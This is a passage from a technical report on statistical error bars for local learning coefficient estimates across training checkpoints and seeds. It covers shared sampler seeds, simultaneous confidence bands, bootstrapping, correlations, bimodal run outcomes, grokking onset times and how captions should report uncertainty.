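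*A sampling criterion for constrained Bayesian optimization with uncertainties* (2021) describes the same trade-off when using one seed throughout a search for the best design. The shared error makes comparisons between designs more stable but leaves what the paper calls a bias in the estimates, which it keeps small by using many random samples. In this report's terms, that error is noise, because it would average out over new sampler seeds and looks like a bias only if the seed never changes.

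In practice the shared error is rarely constant along the curve. *Bayesian Optimization Allowing for Common Random Numbers* (Pearce, Poloczek and Branke, 2019) splits the error of a reused seed into a constant offset, a part that varies smoothly with the input, and white noise. If we take the checkpoint as the input, the offset cancels in every difference between checkpoints. The smooth part cancels between neighbouring checkpoints but not between distant ones. The white noise never cancels, and it is the only part that makes the curve look rough.

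The smooth part is the most likely to mislead. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between neighbouring checkpoints and shrinks by the same factor with each further checkpoint. Between checkpoints ten apart, the correlation is only 0.11, and the standard error of the difference is back up to 2.67. Noise alone can then produce a gentle hill in the curve, rising by 3 and falling again over twenty checkpoints.

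Hoogland and colleagues find their stage boundaries by fitting a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and looking for steps where its slope is close to zero. Smoothing removes jitter between neighbouring estimates, but an error that changes slowly over training can still look like a real bend in the curve. A simple check is to divide the chains into two groups with different sampler seeds and find the boundaries separately in each. Boundaries that appear in only one group are probably noise.

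Smoothing also does less to improve the estimate of a metric's level when checkpoints share noise. Averaging five neighbouring checkpoints with independent errors reduces the standard error from 2 to 0.89. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 1.83. *The effects of common random numbers on stochastic kriging metamodels* (2012) reports the same pattern for a method that fits smooth surfaces to noisy simulations, where common random numbers made the predicted surface worse but its estimated slopes better.

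### The same sampler seeds in every training run

A script that resets the sampler seed to the same number at every checkpoint will often do so for every training run too. Part of the chain noise is then common to all the runs. Let $\kappa$ be the common share of the noise variance. For $S$ runs with $C$ chains each, the grand mean has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{(1-\kappa)\,\sigma_w^2}{SC} + \frac{\kappa\,\sigma_w^2}{C}.$$

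Like the error from a shared test set, the last term doesn't shrink as we add runs and is missing from the scatter between them. With $\sigma_s^2 = 8.5$, $\sigma_w^2 = 16$, four chains and half the noise in common, the standard errors are:

| Runs | Separate sampler seeds | Shared seeds, true value | Shared seeds, calculated from the scatter between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.58 | 2.02 | 1.45 |
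| 30 | 0.65 | 1.53 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 1.45 | 0.32 |

Sharing the seeds makes the average less accurate but its error bar shorter. With 100 runs, the bar is less than a quarter of the right length.

How much noise the runs share depends on its source. Networks trained from different seeds usually have different steep directions. If two networks each have 1,000 equally steep directions, placed at random among a million weights, applying the same pushes to both sets of weights gives their losses a correlation of about 0.001. Shared minibatches are a more serious problem because a difficult batch of text tends to raise every network's loss. The runs could share almost all of the error from computing the checkpoint's loss on a single minibatch.

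The table for seeds A to E can show how to detect the problem. Suppose now that chain 1 used the same sampler seed in all five runs, chain 2 used another, and so on. The four columns average 49, 39.8, 43.8 and 43.4, with a standard deviation of 3.8. If the chains were independent, the standard deviation of the column averages would be about $\sqrt{16/5} = 1.8$. In real data, columns like these would be strong evidence that the runs shared sampler seeds, even if the script was supposed to use separate ones.

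Under that assumption, the variance left after removing the row and column averages is only 2.1, compared with the 16 used for chain noise so far. The variance of the grand mean is

$$\frac{12.5}{5} + \frac{14.3}{4} - \frac{2.1}{20} = 6.0,$$

where 12.5 is the variance of the run averages and 14.3 that of the column averages. The subtraction prevents the remaining noise from counting twice. The standard error is 2.4 instead of 1.58. The estimated seed variance also changes, from 8.5 to $12.5 - 2.1/4 = 12.0$, because the common noise never added to the differences between runs and so should not be subtracted from them.

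Each chain should keep the same sampler seed at every checkpoint when the claim is about changes within a run, but every run needs its own sampler seeds when the claim is about an average over runs. A program can meet both requirements by setting the seed from the run and the chain number but not from the training step. Five runs with four chains each then use twenty sampler seeds.

Sharing sampler seeds across runs can help when ranking the runs or correlating the LLC with another metric, because common noise shifts all the runs together. To compare two training procedures, a researcher can give run 1 of both procedures the same sampler seeds, run 2 of both a different set, and so on. Common noise then cancels within each pair, and sampling errors are independent between pairs. The researcher can calculate the standard error from the scatter of the paired differences.

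### Adding standard errors instead of their squares

Sometimes only the separate standard errors of two estimates are available. If these are $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the estimates have unknown correlation $\rho$, their difference has variance $s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2$, which can't exceed $(s_1 + s_2)^2$. The standard error of the difference is therefore at most $s_1 + s_2$, whatever the correlation. The same bound holds for the sum of the estimates.

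Ji and colleagues used this rule to test whether the eight attention heads in Pythia-1B's first layer affect the loss independently. If they do, the LLC estimate for varying all eight together should equal the sum of the eight separate estimates. Any interaction in the quadratic part of the loss should make the joint estimate smaller. The joint and separate measurements reused the same chain seeds, so their errors could be correlated. But a joint run moves eight times as many weights, so the same seed may not push a given head in the same way, and the researchers could not assume a value for the correlation.

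At the last checkpoint, on synthetic brackets, the joint estimate was 3.899 ± 0.016 and the sum was 4.137 ± 0.026, where 0.026 is the sum of eight standard errors. The standard error of the gap is at most $0.016 + 0.026 = 0.042$, whatever the correlation between the estimates. The gap of 0.238 is 5.7 times this bound, so sampling noise is a very unlikely explanation.

At two earlier checkpoints, the gaps on synthetic brackets were only 1.7 and 1.8 times the bound. These results are harder to interpret because the bound can be far too wide. At step 32,000, the joint estimate was 1.798 ± 0.009 and the sum was 1.837 ± 0.013, a gap of 0.039. If all the errors were independent and the eight heads had equal standard errors, the gap's standard error would be about 0.010, and the gap would be almost four times that. The bound therefore doesn't rule out an interaction at that checkpoint. Calculating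 the gap separately for each of the four chain seeds would be a better test, because the scatter of those four gaps would include the effect of any correlation between the errors. This should be possible, since Ji and colleagues recorded the average of every chain.

A wide bound is cautious only for a claim that two numbers differ, because it makes a claim that they agree easier to support. Ji and colleagues also used the bound to test the sampler's move size, and all 36 differences were within three bounds. If the two measurements have equal, independent errors, three bounds are 4.2 standard errors of the difference, so a moderate difference could go unnoticed. The tiny change in the median estimate is better evidence of agreement.

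### Pointwise and simultaneous bands

The shaded band around a training curve usually joins separate intervals, one for each checkpoint. A 95% pointwise band has a 95% chance of containing the true value at any checkpoint chosen in advance, but a smaller chance of containing the whole true curve. With 154 checkpoints, as in Pythia, about eight true values would lie outside the band on average. If the errors were independent, the chance that the band contained all 154 true values would be 0.04%.

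A simultaneous band contains the whole curve with 95% probability. *Calculating probabilistic excursion sets and related quantities using excursions* (2016) recommends one when the reader will interpret the points jointly. People nearly always read training curves this way. A pointwise band is enough for "the average LLC at the final checkpoint is 44 ± 4.4". Claims such as "the LLC never falls below 30" or "the two procedures differ somewhere between steps 1,000 and 5,000" need a simultaneous band, and for the second claim the band must be around the difference between the curves.

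The simplest method divides the 5% error rate by the number of checkpoints. With 154 checkpoints, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 3.6 if the standard deviation is known, from 2.05 to 4.1 if it is estimated from 30 runs, and from 2.78 to 11.5 if it is estimated from five. With five runs, a standard error of 1.58 would give a half-width of 18, which is useless for most purposes.

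That method is valid for any correlation, but it makes the band wider than necessary when errors move together along the curve. If the error were the same at every checkpoint, the pointwise band would already be simultaneous. Researchers usually find a suitable multiplier by simulation or resampling, as *Analysing kinematic data from recreational runners using functional data analysis* (2024) explains. They generate many plausible average curves, record each one's largest deviation from the estimate in standard errors, and use the 95th percentile of these largest deviations as the multiplier.

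*Fast and Fair Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Functional Parameters* (Liebl and Reimherr, 2019) gives a nearly closed formula for these bands, with a correction for small samples. One version balances the error rate between stretches of the curve, which would suit claims about separate stages of training. But no formula can make up for having very few curves, because the correlation along the curve and the standard error at each checkpoint must both be estimated from those same runs.

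A change should be judged from each run's own rise, rather than from either kind of band around the level. The calculation for one network likewise started from each chain's rise. Suppose the five runs' LLC estimates rise by 3, 4, 2, 3 and 3 between two checkpoints. The average rise is 3.0 ± 0.9, although the average level at each checkpoint may be uncertain by ±4.4 and the two intervals overlap heavily. Runs that start high tend to stay high, so most of the difference between runs cancels in the subtraction.

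### Resampling whole runs

A bootstrap over runs can put an interval on almost any feature of the average curve, such as its peak, its steepest slope or the step where it levels off. Each resample draws $S$ runs with replacement, averages their entire curves, and recomputes the feature from that average. Curves are kept whole because drawing different runs at each checkpoint would destroy the correlation between checkpoints and make the average curve unrealistically jagged.

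If the runs have separate sampler seeds, each run's curve already contains its own chain noise, and also resampling the chains within the chosen runs would count that noise twice. If the runs share seeds, resampling the runs misses the noise they have in common, so the chains need resampling too, with the same chains chosen for every run, as in the multi-bootstrap.

With five runs, the intervals are too narrow for two reasons. The variance between runs comes out a fifth too small, as in the multi-bootstrap, and this lowers the standard error in the worked example from 1.58 to 1.41. The usual percentile interval also behaves roughly like a normal interval, with a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 2.78. Together, these effects reduce the half-width from 4.4 to about 2.8, and with normally distributed runs the interval contains the true average about 85% of the time rather than 95%.

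More resamples don't help, because five runs allow only 126 different combinations. No resampled average can be higher than the highest run or lower than the lowest. With 30 runs, the interval is only about 6% too narrow. With five, I would plot each curve separately and use the t-distribution for a few quantities chosen in advance, especially if the runs transition at different steps.

A bootstrap over checkpoints from one training run measures how consistent a relationship was during that run, but not how it might differ in another. Ji and colleagues used this method on a single run of Pythia-1B. For each of 144 components, they correlated changes in the steepness of the loss for that component with changes in the effect of removing it. The median correlation was 0.51. They computed intervals by resampling blocks of 16 neighbouring checkpoints, to allow for the correlation between neighbours,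 and the interval was entirely above zero for 88% of the components.

### Correlations across runs

Researchers often want to know whether runs with a higher LLC also score higher on something else, such as probe accuracy. Noise in either metric weakens the correlation. Write a run's measured LLC as its noise-free value plus an error that is unrelated to the other metric. The error leaves the covariance between the two metrics unchanged but raises the variance of the LLC from $\sigma_s^2$ to $\sigma_s^2/R$, where $R$ is the reliability. A correlation divides the covariance by both standard deviations, so

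$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

in large samples, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two metrics.

In the worked example with separate sampler seeds, the LLC's reliability of 0.68 alone gives the factor of 0.82 mentioned earlier. Noise in the other metric lowers this factor further. The probe accuracy, with an observed standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs and a real one of 0.58, has a reliability of 0.53, which brings the combined factor to 0.60. A true correlation of 0.7 would then appear as 0.42.

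With five runs, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Even if the LLC and a noise-free second metric were perfectly related, the measured correlation in a study of this size would typically be about 0.82, which is not significant. A weak correlation from a few noisy runs is therefore poor evidence that two metrics are unrelated.

Dividing the measured correlation by $\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$ corrects for the noise, but the correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates. The interval for the LLC's reliability ran from 0 to 0.96, so the divisor could be anything from 0 to 0.98. The correction also enlarges the correlation's sampling error and can give values above 1. Using more chains per run is safer because it raises the reliability itself.

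The formula fails when the two metrics share errors. The LLC estimate subtracts the checkpoint's measured loss, so if a study correlates the LLC with that same measurement, an error that makes the loss too high also makes the LLC too low. This creates a negative correlation even if the true quantities are unrelated. Using separate data to measure the loss for the comparison avoids this.

Noise weakens correlations between changes the most, because subtracting two checkpoints removes most of the signal but may leave most of the noise. Suppose the real rise between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1 between runs. With four chains and independent errors, the noise variance of the measured rise is 8, so its reliability is 1/9 and a true correlation is multiplied by 1/3. If each chain keeps its sampler seed and $\rho$ is 0.8, the noise variance falls to 1.6 and the true correlation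 is multiplied by 0.62.

Ji and colleagues report a drop of this kind within a single training run. Across checkpoints, the SGLD estimates for Pythia-1B's components had a median correlation of 0.75 with the score of a probe for the distance to the last unmatched bracket. The correlation was 0.60 after removing the steady trend over training, and only 0.05 between changes from one checkpoint to the next. Either the two metrics share slow changes but their checkpoint-to-checkpoint changes are unrelated, or noise hides a relationship between the latter. Repeating the sweep with new sampler seeds and the probe with new strings would show how reliable the measured changes are, and so whether a correlation of 0.05 is informative.

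## When runs differ in kind or by orders of magnitude

The average over runs can describe the networks poorly even when its standard error is tiny. This happens when a sudden change occurs in only some runs, when it occurs at a different step in each run, or when values differ between runs by factors of thousands.

### Two steps that average to a slope

In two hypothetical runs, the LLC climbs from 20 to 60 and is flat before and after. The climb happens between steps 2,000 and 3,000 in run 1 and between steps 3,000 and 4,000 in run 2.

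| Training step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2,500 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3,500 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The mean climbs steadily for 2,000 steps, at half the speed of either run. At step 3,000 it is 40, although one network has finished its climb and the other hasn't started. The standard error at that step is 20, and a reader would probably think the wide error bar means that networks scatter around 40.

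Now suppose there are many runs, and each jumps almost instantly from a level $L$ to a level $H$. If $F(t)$ is the share of runs that have jumped by step $t$, the mean and the standard deviation between runs are

$$L + (H-L)\,F(t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (H-L)\sqrt{F(t)\,\big(1-F(t)\big)}.$$

The mean curve therefore shows how the onsets are distributed, but not the shape of the change within a run. If half the runs never jump, the mean ends at the same height as if every run had climbed halfway.

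Plotting every run as a separate thin line avoids the problem. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) does this with five seeds of an image classifier. Under one of the training methods it studies, each run follows a stable path, but the paths end at different points, so averaging them would create variability that no single run has. However, plotting every run gives no single number to quote, and a hundred overlapping lines are hard to read.

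### Runs of two kinds

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers with hundreds of seeds to add numbers, then tested them on longer sums than any in the training data. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. As model size increased, the most common accuracy jumped, while the mean rose more smoothly because the share of successful runs grew.

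Scoring can create artificial clusters, because an answer with one wrong digit counts as completely wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the model's largest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously, and the clusters remained. They then took 80 copies of a language model with half a billion weights, reinitialised the last attention layer and output layer of each, trained them further, and again found two clusters. The copies' losses on multiple-choice questions gave p < 0.001 on Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of values is from the nearest single-peaked distribution. The copies started with most of the same weights, so they probably understate how much full training runs would differ.

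Suppose 20 runs end in two clusters, 5 with an LLC of 60 and 15 with an LLC of 20. The mean is 30 and the standard deviation is 17.8. An error bar of one standard deviation extends from 12 to 48, which excludes all five high runs and reaches well below the lowest run. The normal-theory prediction interval for a new run is −8 to 68, although a new run would land at 20 or 60. The 95% interval for the mean, 30 ± 8.3, is still reasonable, but no run has an LLC near 30.

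Zhao and colleagues instead report the fraction of runs above 20% accuracy and, separately, the mean accuracy of those runs. This helped with a counting task, where the overall mean fell over some ranges of model size while the mean of the successful runs kept rising. However, the successful runs are a selected group, so a training procedure that improves every run can still lower their mean by bringing weaker runs just above the threshold. The mean should therefore be reported with the fraction of successful runs.

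A small study can also miss one of the clusters. If a quarter of runs transition, 24% of five-run studies will contain no transition. A study needs 11 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### The fraction of runs that transition

One researcher described such a case in a 2026 forum post about a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has to store several features in two dimensions. In the textbook account, the effective rank of the weights (roughly, the number of dimensions they use) stays near 1.81 and then jumps to 2.00. The researcher reports this plateau and jump in only about 5 of 20 seeds. The effective rank comes directly from the weights, without a sampler, so chain noise can't explain the differences. But this is one person's account, and the count depends on what they accepted as a clean jump.

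The binomial standard error used for probe accuracies works badly with so few runs. If all five runs of a study transition, it is zero. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true fraction $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from $p$ itself. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

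For 5 of 20 runs, the interval is 11% to 47%.

Transition fractions are also useful for studying grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and reported the share of seeds that grokked. Ootani then repeated 300 seeds with a different number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. The outcome changed for 49 of the seeds, but the number that grokked only rose from 74 to 81.

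A training seed therefore doesn't fully determine a run. The fraction of seeds that grok can be reproducible on another machine even if the outcome for a particular seed is not. Ootani's earlier results suggested that changing the number of threads cut the grokking rate from 95% to 55%, but the comparison of 300 paired seeds did not support this.

The table gives Wilson intervals for several published counts.

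| Runs | Event | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, language model | First four stages appear | 5 of 5 | 57–100% |
| Hoogland and colleagues, language model | Last stage splits further | 3 of 5 | 23–88% |
| Forum post, toy model | Clean plateau and jump | about 5 of 20 | 11–47% |
| *Dead-Direction Signatures*, parity task | Grokking | 30 of 30 | 89–100% |
| Ootani, one thread | Grokking | 74 of 300 | 20–30% |

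Even if a stage appears in all five runs, it could still be absent from two in five runs of the procedure overall. Comparing fractions between two procedures takes many more runs. Detecting a difference between 25% and 50% with 80% probability takes about 58 runs of each procedure. A fraction also leaves out the size and timing of the change, which need to be reported separately.

### Onset times

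Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured when small networks grok, defined as the first step with test accuracy above 95%. The main experiment covered 384 combinations of settings with one seed each. To estimate the variation between seeds, Kataria reran 10 combinations with five seeds each. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) had a median of 8%. The maximum given in the text was 18%, for a combination near the boundary between settings that grok and settings that don't.

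The paper's table of the 10 combinations includes one with a coefficient of variation of 68%, so 18% can't be the maximum. In that combination, only four of the five runs grokked, with a mean onset of 350 steps. This mean probably leaves out the fifth run, because the onsets appear to be multiples of 100, and five such numbers can't average 350, though four can. If the fifth run didn't grok within 150,000 steps, counting its onset as 150,000 would raise the mean to 30,280, which would still be too low if it grokked later.

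Statisticians call an onset censored when they know only that it is later than some step. Dropping censored runs makes the average onset too early. The median over all runs avoids this problem as long as more than half of them transition, because it doesn't depend on how late the others are.

Survival models, developed for times until death or failure, can use censored runs too. Kataria fitted one to all 356 completed runs of the main experiment, 59 of them censored. The model assumes that every run would eventually grok, which is hard to reconcile with Kataria's conjecture that networks never grok when weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) is too weak. If some runs never grok, it is clearer to report separately the fraction that grok by a stated step and when those runs grok.

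The measured onset also depends on the threshold and on how often the researcher saves a checkpoint. In Kataria's experiment, lowering the accuracy threshold from 99% to 85% raised the number of runs counted as grokked from 287 to 301. In the parity task of *Dead-Direction Signatures*, the 30 runs grokked at step 7,100 ± 2,600, but the checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart, so each onset is uncertain by up to that much.

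### Aligning runs by the event

When runs go through the same change at different times, plotting each run against steps since its own onset aligns them. In the two-run example, the curves then coincide, and the mean again climbs by 40 in 1,000 steps.

*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) aligns the learning curves of simulated agents that search for a target. Each agent acts at random until it happens to reach the target, so this initial period has a random length. An attempt lasts at most 200 time steps, and the aligned curves start when an agent's average attempt length first drops below 180 steps. According to the paper, the length of the initial period doesn't affect how the agent learns afterwards, which makes the alignment meaningful. The length might matter in other settings, for instance if the learning rate falls on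 a fixed schedule and runs with a longer initial period leave it at a lower rate.

Alignment removes the variation in onset from the plot, so the onsets have to be reported separately. It also leaves out runs that never transition. In another experiment, *Dead-Direction Signatures* analyses only the 101 of 120 networks that grokked, so its conclusions from that experiment apply only to such networks.

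Alignment can even make noise look like a transition. Suppose the noise-free LLC stays at 40, each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, and the researcher takes the first estimate above 43 as the onset. The estimates at these onsets average 43.9 and those at the next checkpoint average 40, so the aligned mean has a spike of about 4 even though the noise-free LLC did not change in any run. Finding the onset with a different metric prevents this. *Dead-Direction Signatures*, for example, aligns its LLC curves by validation accuracy. Researchers can also find the onset with one group of chains and draw the curve with another, using different sampler seeds.

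### Values spread over orders of magnitude

Runs can all go through the same change and still end with very different values. *Dead-Direction Signatures* measured how strongly a layer of the parity network responds in its least-used direction. At step 20,000, this measure ranged from $2.6 \times 10^{-9}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ across 30 seeds, a factor of about 4,600.

A related measure, of how much the loss gradients vary in that direction, shows what such a spread does to an average. The paper reports the factor by which it changed after grokking:

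| Summary of 30 runs | Value | Range given with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $2.6 \times 10^8$ | ± $1.3 \times 10^9$ (standard deviation) |
| Geometric mean | $8.7 \times 10^5$ | $2.5 \times 10^5$ to $3.1 \times 10^6$ (95% interval) |
| Median | $8.6 \times 10^5$ | $1.1 \times 10^5$ to $5.8 \times 10^6$ (middle half of runs) |

The mean is 300 times the median. The standard deviation is five times the mean, close to the maximum of about 5.5 times for 30 positive numbers, so a single run contributes at least three quarters of the mean. The usual 95% interval would extend from about $-2.3 \times 10^8$ to $7.5 \times 10^8$, although the factor can't be less than 1.

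The geometric mean is found by averaging the logarithms of the values and exponentiating the result. Its interval is symmetric on the log scale, so it extends by a factor of about 3.5 in each direction. The paper uses the geometric mean as the main summary and the median as a check, and here the two nearly agree. The LLC in the same 30 runs changed by a factor of 1.10 under all three summaries, so the choice of summary made no difference.

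Logarithms don't exist for zero or negative values, and a noisy LLC estimate can be negative. Dropping those estimates would make the average too high. Logarithms also magnify noise in small values. A standard error of 2 is 0.4% of an LLC of 500 but 40% of an LLC of 5. The paper attributes part of the variation in the parity task's gradient measure to the limits of 32-bit arithmetic, so a similar effect may have widened the spread there.

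The median works with negative values but is imprecise in small studies. With five runs, the range from the lowest to the highest value contains the true median only 94% of the time, so no rank-based interval reaches 95% coverage. If a claim concerns an expected total, such as the average compute runs need before they grok, the ordinary mean is the right quantity, even though a few extreme runs dominate it.

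### What more chains can and cannot do

All the chains of a run start from the same network, so even a thousand of them can't show how often other seeds make the transition, how much later they make it, or how far their values are from this run's.

*Dead-Direction Signatures* tested how much extra sampling reduces the spread between seeds. For five networks trained on modular addition, it repeated the LLC estimates with about eight times as many sampler steps. The standard deviation within a run fell by a third, from 15.9 to 10.6, but the standard deviation across seeds fell only from 80.1 to 75.9. Subtracting the original noise variance also predicts only a small drop, to $\sqrt{80.1^2 - 15.9^2} = 78.5$, even if the noise were removed entirely.

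More chains in every run can, however, help to sort the runs into kinds. Suppose that a quarter of runs have a real LLC jump of 6 between two checkpoints and the rest stay flat. The researcher counts a run as jumping if its estimate rises by more than 3. With independent errors and a standard deviation of 4 for a single chain, the results are:

| Chains per checkpoint | Flat runs counted as jumping | Real jumps missed | Share of runs counted as jumping |
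|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 4 | 14% | 14% | 32% |
| 16 | 2% | 2% | 26% |

The counted share is too high because there are more flat runs to misclassify than jumping ones. Training more runs doesn't correct this error. With one chain per checkpoint, a thousand runs would give a precise estimate of 40% when the true share is 25%. The error is much worse if the researcher searches the whole curve for a jump. With four chains and 20 separate pairs of checkpoints, 96% of flat runs would show a rise of more than 3 somewhere.

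Chain noise can also hide a split between two kinds of run. Two equally large, normally distributed clusters form two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If the runs have noise-free values of either 40 or 46, single-chain estimates with a standard deviation of 4 form one broad peak. Averaging four chains per run halves the standard deviation, and two peaks appear if there are enough runs to show them.

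The last stage of Hoogland and colleagues' language model is hard to interpret for this reason. That stage splits in three of the five runs. The boundaries in those three could be false, or noise could be hiding real ones in the other two. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries also depend on the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for calling a slope flat and the spacing of the checkpoints, and they draw no conclusion from the split in their main run. Repeating the estimates for all five networks with new sampler seeds would show which boundaries persist, as repeated evaluation did for the noisy yes-or-no verdict on the game-playing agents. There would still be only five runs for estimating how often the split occurs.

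## Reporting the result and judging published error bars

A reader can't judge an error bar without knowing what the researcher repeated to get it. The table for seeds A to E gives bars from 1.08 to 4.2 depending on the calculation, and a graph alone doesn't show which calculation the researcher used.

### What a caption needs

A caption, or the text next to it, should give:

- the unit that the researcher repeated, such as whole training runs, chains from one checkpoint, or probe fits;
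- the number of training seeds, the number of chains per seed, and the number of draws per chain after the burn-in ("n = 20" could mean twenty runs or five runs with four chains each);
- whether the bar is a standard deviation, a standard error or an interval, and for an interval, its confidence level and how the researcher calculated it;
- what stayed the same across the repeats, including the training step, the data and the sampler settings;
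- whether different checkpoints or different runs shared sampler seeds;
- how many chains or runs failed or were missing from the average.

Suppose that each chain in the table for seeds A to E kept 1,000 draws after a burn-in of 500. A caption for a claim about seed A's network could then read:

> The LLC estimate for the final checkpoint of the run with training seed A is 40 ± 6.6. The range is a 95% confidence interval calculated from the scatter of four chains (standard error 2.1, t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom). The chains used the same checkpoint, data and sampler settings but different sampler seeds, and each kept 1,000 draws after a burn-in of 500. The interval does not include differences between training runs.

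A claim about the training procedure needs a different caption:

> The mean LLC estimate at the final checkpoint was 44 ± 4.4 across five runs that differed only in training seed. The range is a 95% confidence interval based on the scatter of the five run means (standard deviation 3.5, standard error 1.58, t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom). Each run mean is the average of four chains, with 1,000 draws kept per chain after a burn-in of 500. All twenty chains used the same sampler settings but different sampler seeds. Single chains have a standard deviation of 4.0 around their run's mean.

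The last sentence lets a reader subtract the chain noise and plan a new study. Publishing every chain's average is even better, because readers can also calculate errors for differences between checkpoints and check for shared sampler seeds. Five runs with four chains at each of 154 checkpoints produce only 3,080 averages.

A caption for a probe result should give the numbers of fitting samples and test sequences instead of the numbers of chains and draws. It should also make clear whether the error bar applies to new test sequences or only to the ones in the study.

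### Showing both spreads in one figure

Dots work well for the chains, with an error bar only for the average over runs. In a plot of the final checkpoint, each training seed has a column of four small grey dots for its chains and a larger black dot for their mean. The grand mean of 44 is set apart to the right of seed E, with a bar from 39.6 to 48.4 for its interval. The spread of grey dots within a column shows the chain noise. The spread of black dots across columns shows the variation between run means, which includes some chain noise that remains after averaging.

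A plot showing a standard error of 2.1 on seed A's mean and 1.58 on the grand mean would be easy to misread, because the two bars look alike but the first is calculated across chains and the second across runs.

A training curve has no room for dots at every checkpoint, so the five runs can be thin lines with a shaded interval around their mean. The chain noise can go in a corner of the plot as a vertical bar, labelled as the standard error of one run's four-chain mean, which is 2 in the example. If the noise grows during training, the plot needs one bar for early checkpoints and another for late ones. A darker band inside the shaded interval works less well, because readers may think both bands show uncertainty about the same average.

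### What the checklists ask for

NeurIPS (2026), a major machine learning conference, rejects submissions that don't include its paper checklist. Under the checklist's guidelines on statistical significance, the "factors of variability that the error bars are capturing should be clearly stated". The examples given are the train/test split, the initialisation, the random drawing of some parameter, and a whole run under given conditions. Authors should also explain how they calculated the bars, state assumptions such as normally distributed errors, and say whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors.

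Authors could follow all of these guidelines and still use the wrong error bar. "Standard error over four chains" is a clear description, but it doesn't support a claim about a training procedure. The item doesn't require the source of variability to match the claim, nor does it ask for the number of repeats. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist*, a separate list for authors, asks for the exact numbers of training runs and evaluation runs. From those two numbers, a reader could tell that four evaluations came from one network.

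Authors may answer "No" to the NeurIPS question if they give a reason, such as the compute needed for error bars. That is a fair reason for not training a large model five times, but a weak one for omitting the scatter between chains, since anyone who ran several chains already has the numbers.

The guidelines also recommend reporting a "2-sigma" bar rather than a 96% interval when the authors haven't checked that errors are normal. With five runs, a bar of two standard errors contains the true average only 88% of the time even if the errors are normal, so the caption should also give the number of runs and the multiplier. The guidelines advise against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as the three-run interval calculated earlier from *Projected Distillation*, which went above an accuracy of 1.

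### Error bars in five LLC studies

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 small networks on modular addition and analysed the 168 that grokked. In another experiment, Lakkapragada fitted polynomials to data and measured their LLC, with ten repetitions for each degree. The table compares these two experiments with plots and estimates from four other LLC studies. "Unstated" means the paper doesn't give the information.

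| Study and result | Chains | Draws kept per chain | Training seeds | What the bar shows | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, final LLC | 8 | 1,500 | One run for each of 24 training distributions | Unstated | A pattern across these 24 networks |
| *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, main LLC curve | 3 | 600 | 100 | Standard deviation across seeds | Spread between measured runs, and their average after conversion to a standard error |
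| *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, other LLC plots | 3 | 600 | Unstated (baseline seed 0) | Unstated | Patterns in the networks plotted |
| Lakkapragada, modular addition | Unstated | Unstated (500 steps) | 500 networks, 168 analysed | No bar; a histogram and a scatter plot show the runs | Variation between networks that grokked |
| Lakkapragada, polynomials | Unstated | Unstated (2,000 steps) | 10 repetitions per degree | Unstated in the caption; the text describes a standard deviation | Average over new data and new training runs |
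| Hoogland and colleagues, regression model | 10 | 4,000 | One run in this plot | Standard deviation across chains | The LLC curve of one network |
| Ji and colleagues, calibrated sampler | 4 | At least 512 | One run | Standard error | One checkpoint with fixed inputs |

The caption of the basin-selection paper's main plot refers only to "random seeds", but these are almost certainly training seeds. The plot also shows loss and accuracy curves averaged over them, and changing the sampler seed can't affect either curve. Dividing the plotted standard deviation by √100 gives the standard error of the average curve, provided that the runs had separate sampler seeds, which the paper doesn't specify.

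The same paper presents repetitions with other task sizes, network widths, learning rates and weight decays as evidence of statistical significance. Those repetitions show whether the pattern holds under different settings, but they don't measure how much the LLC varies between seeds when the settings stay the same.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, the 24 networks differ in how many distinct regression tasks their training data contained. They all started from the same initial weights, and the paper lists a single training seed. A rise in the LLC with the number of tasks is therefore a pattern across networks, and readers can't tell from it how much one network's LLC would change if it were retrained with a different seed.

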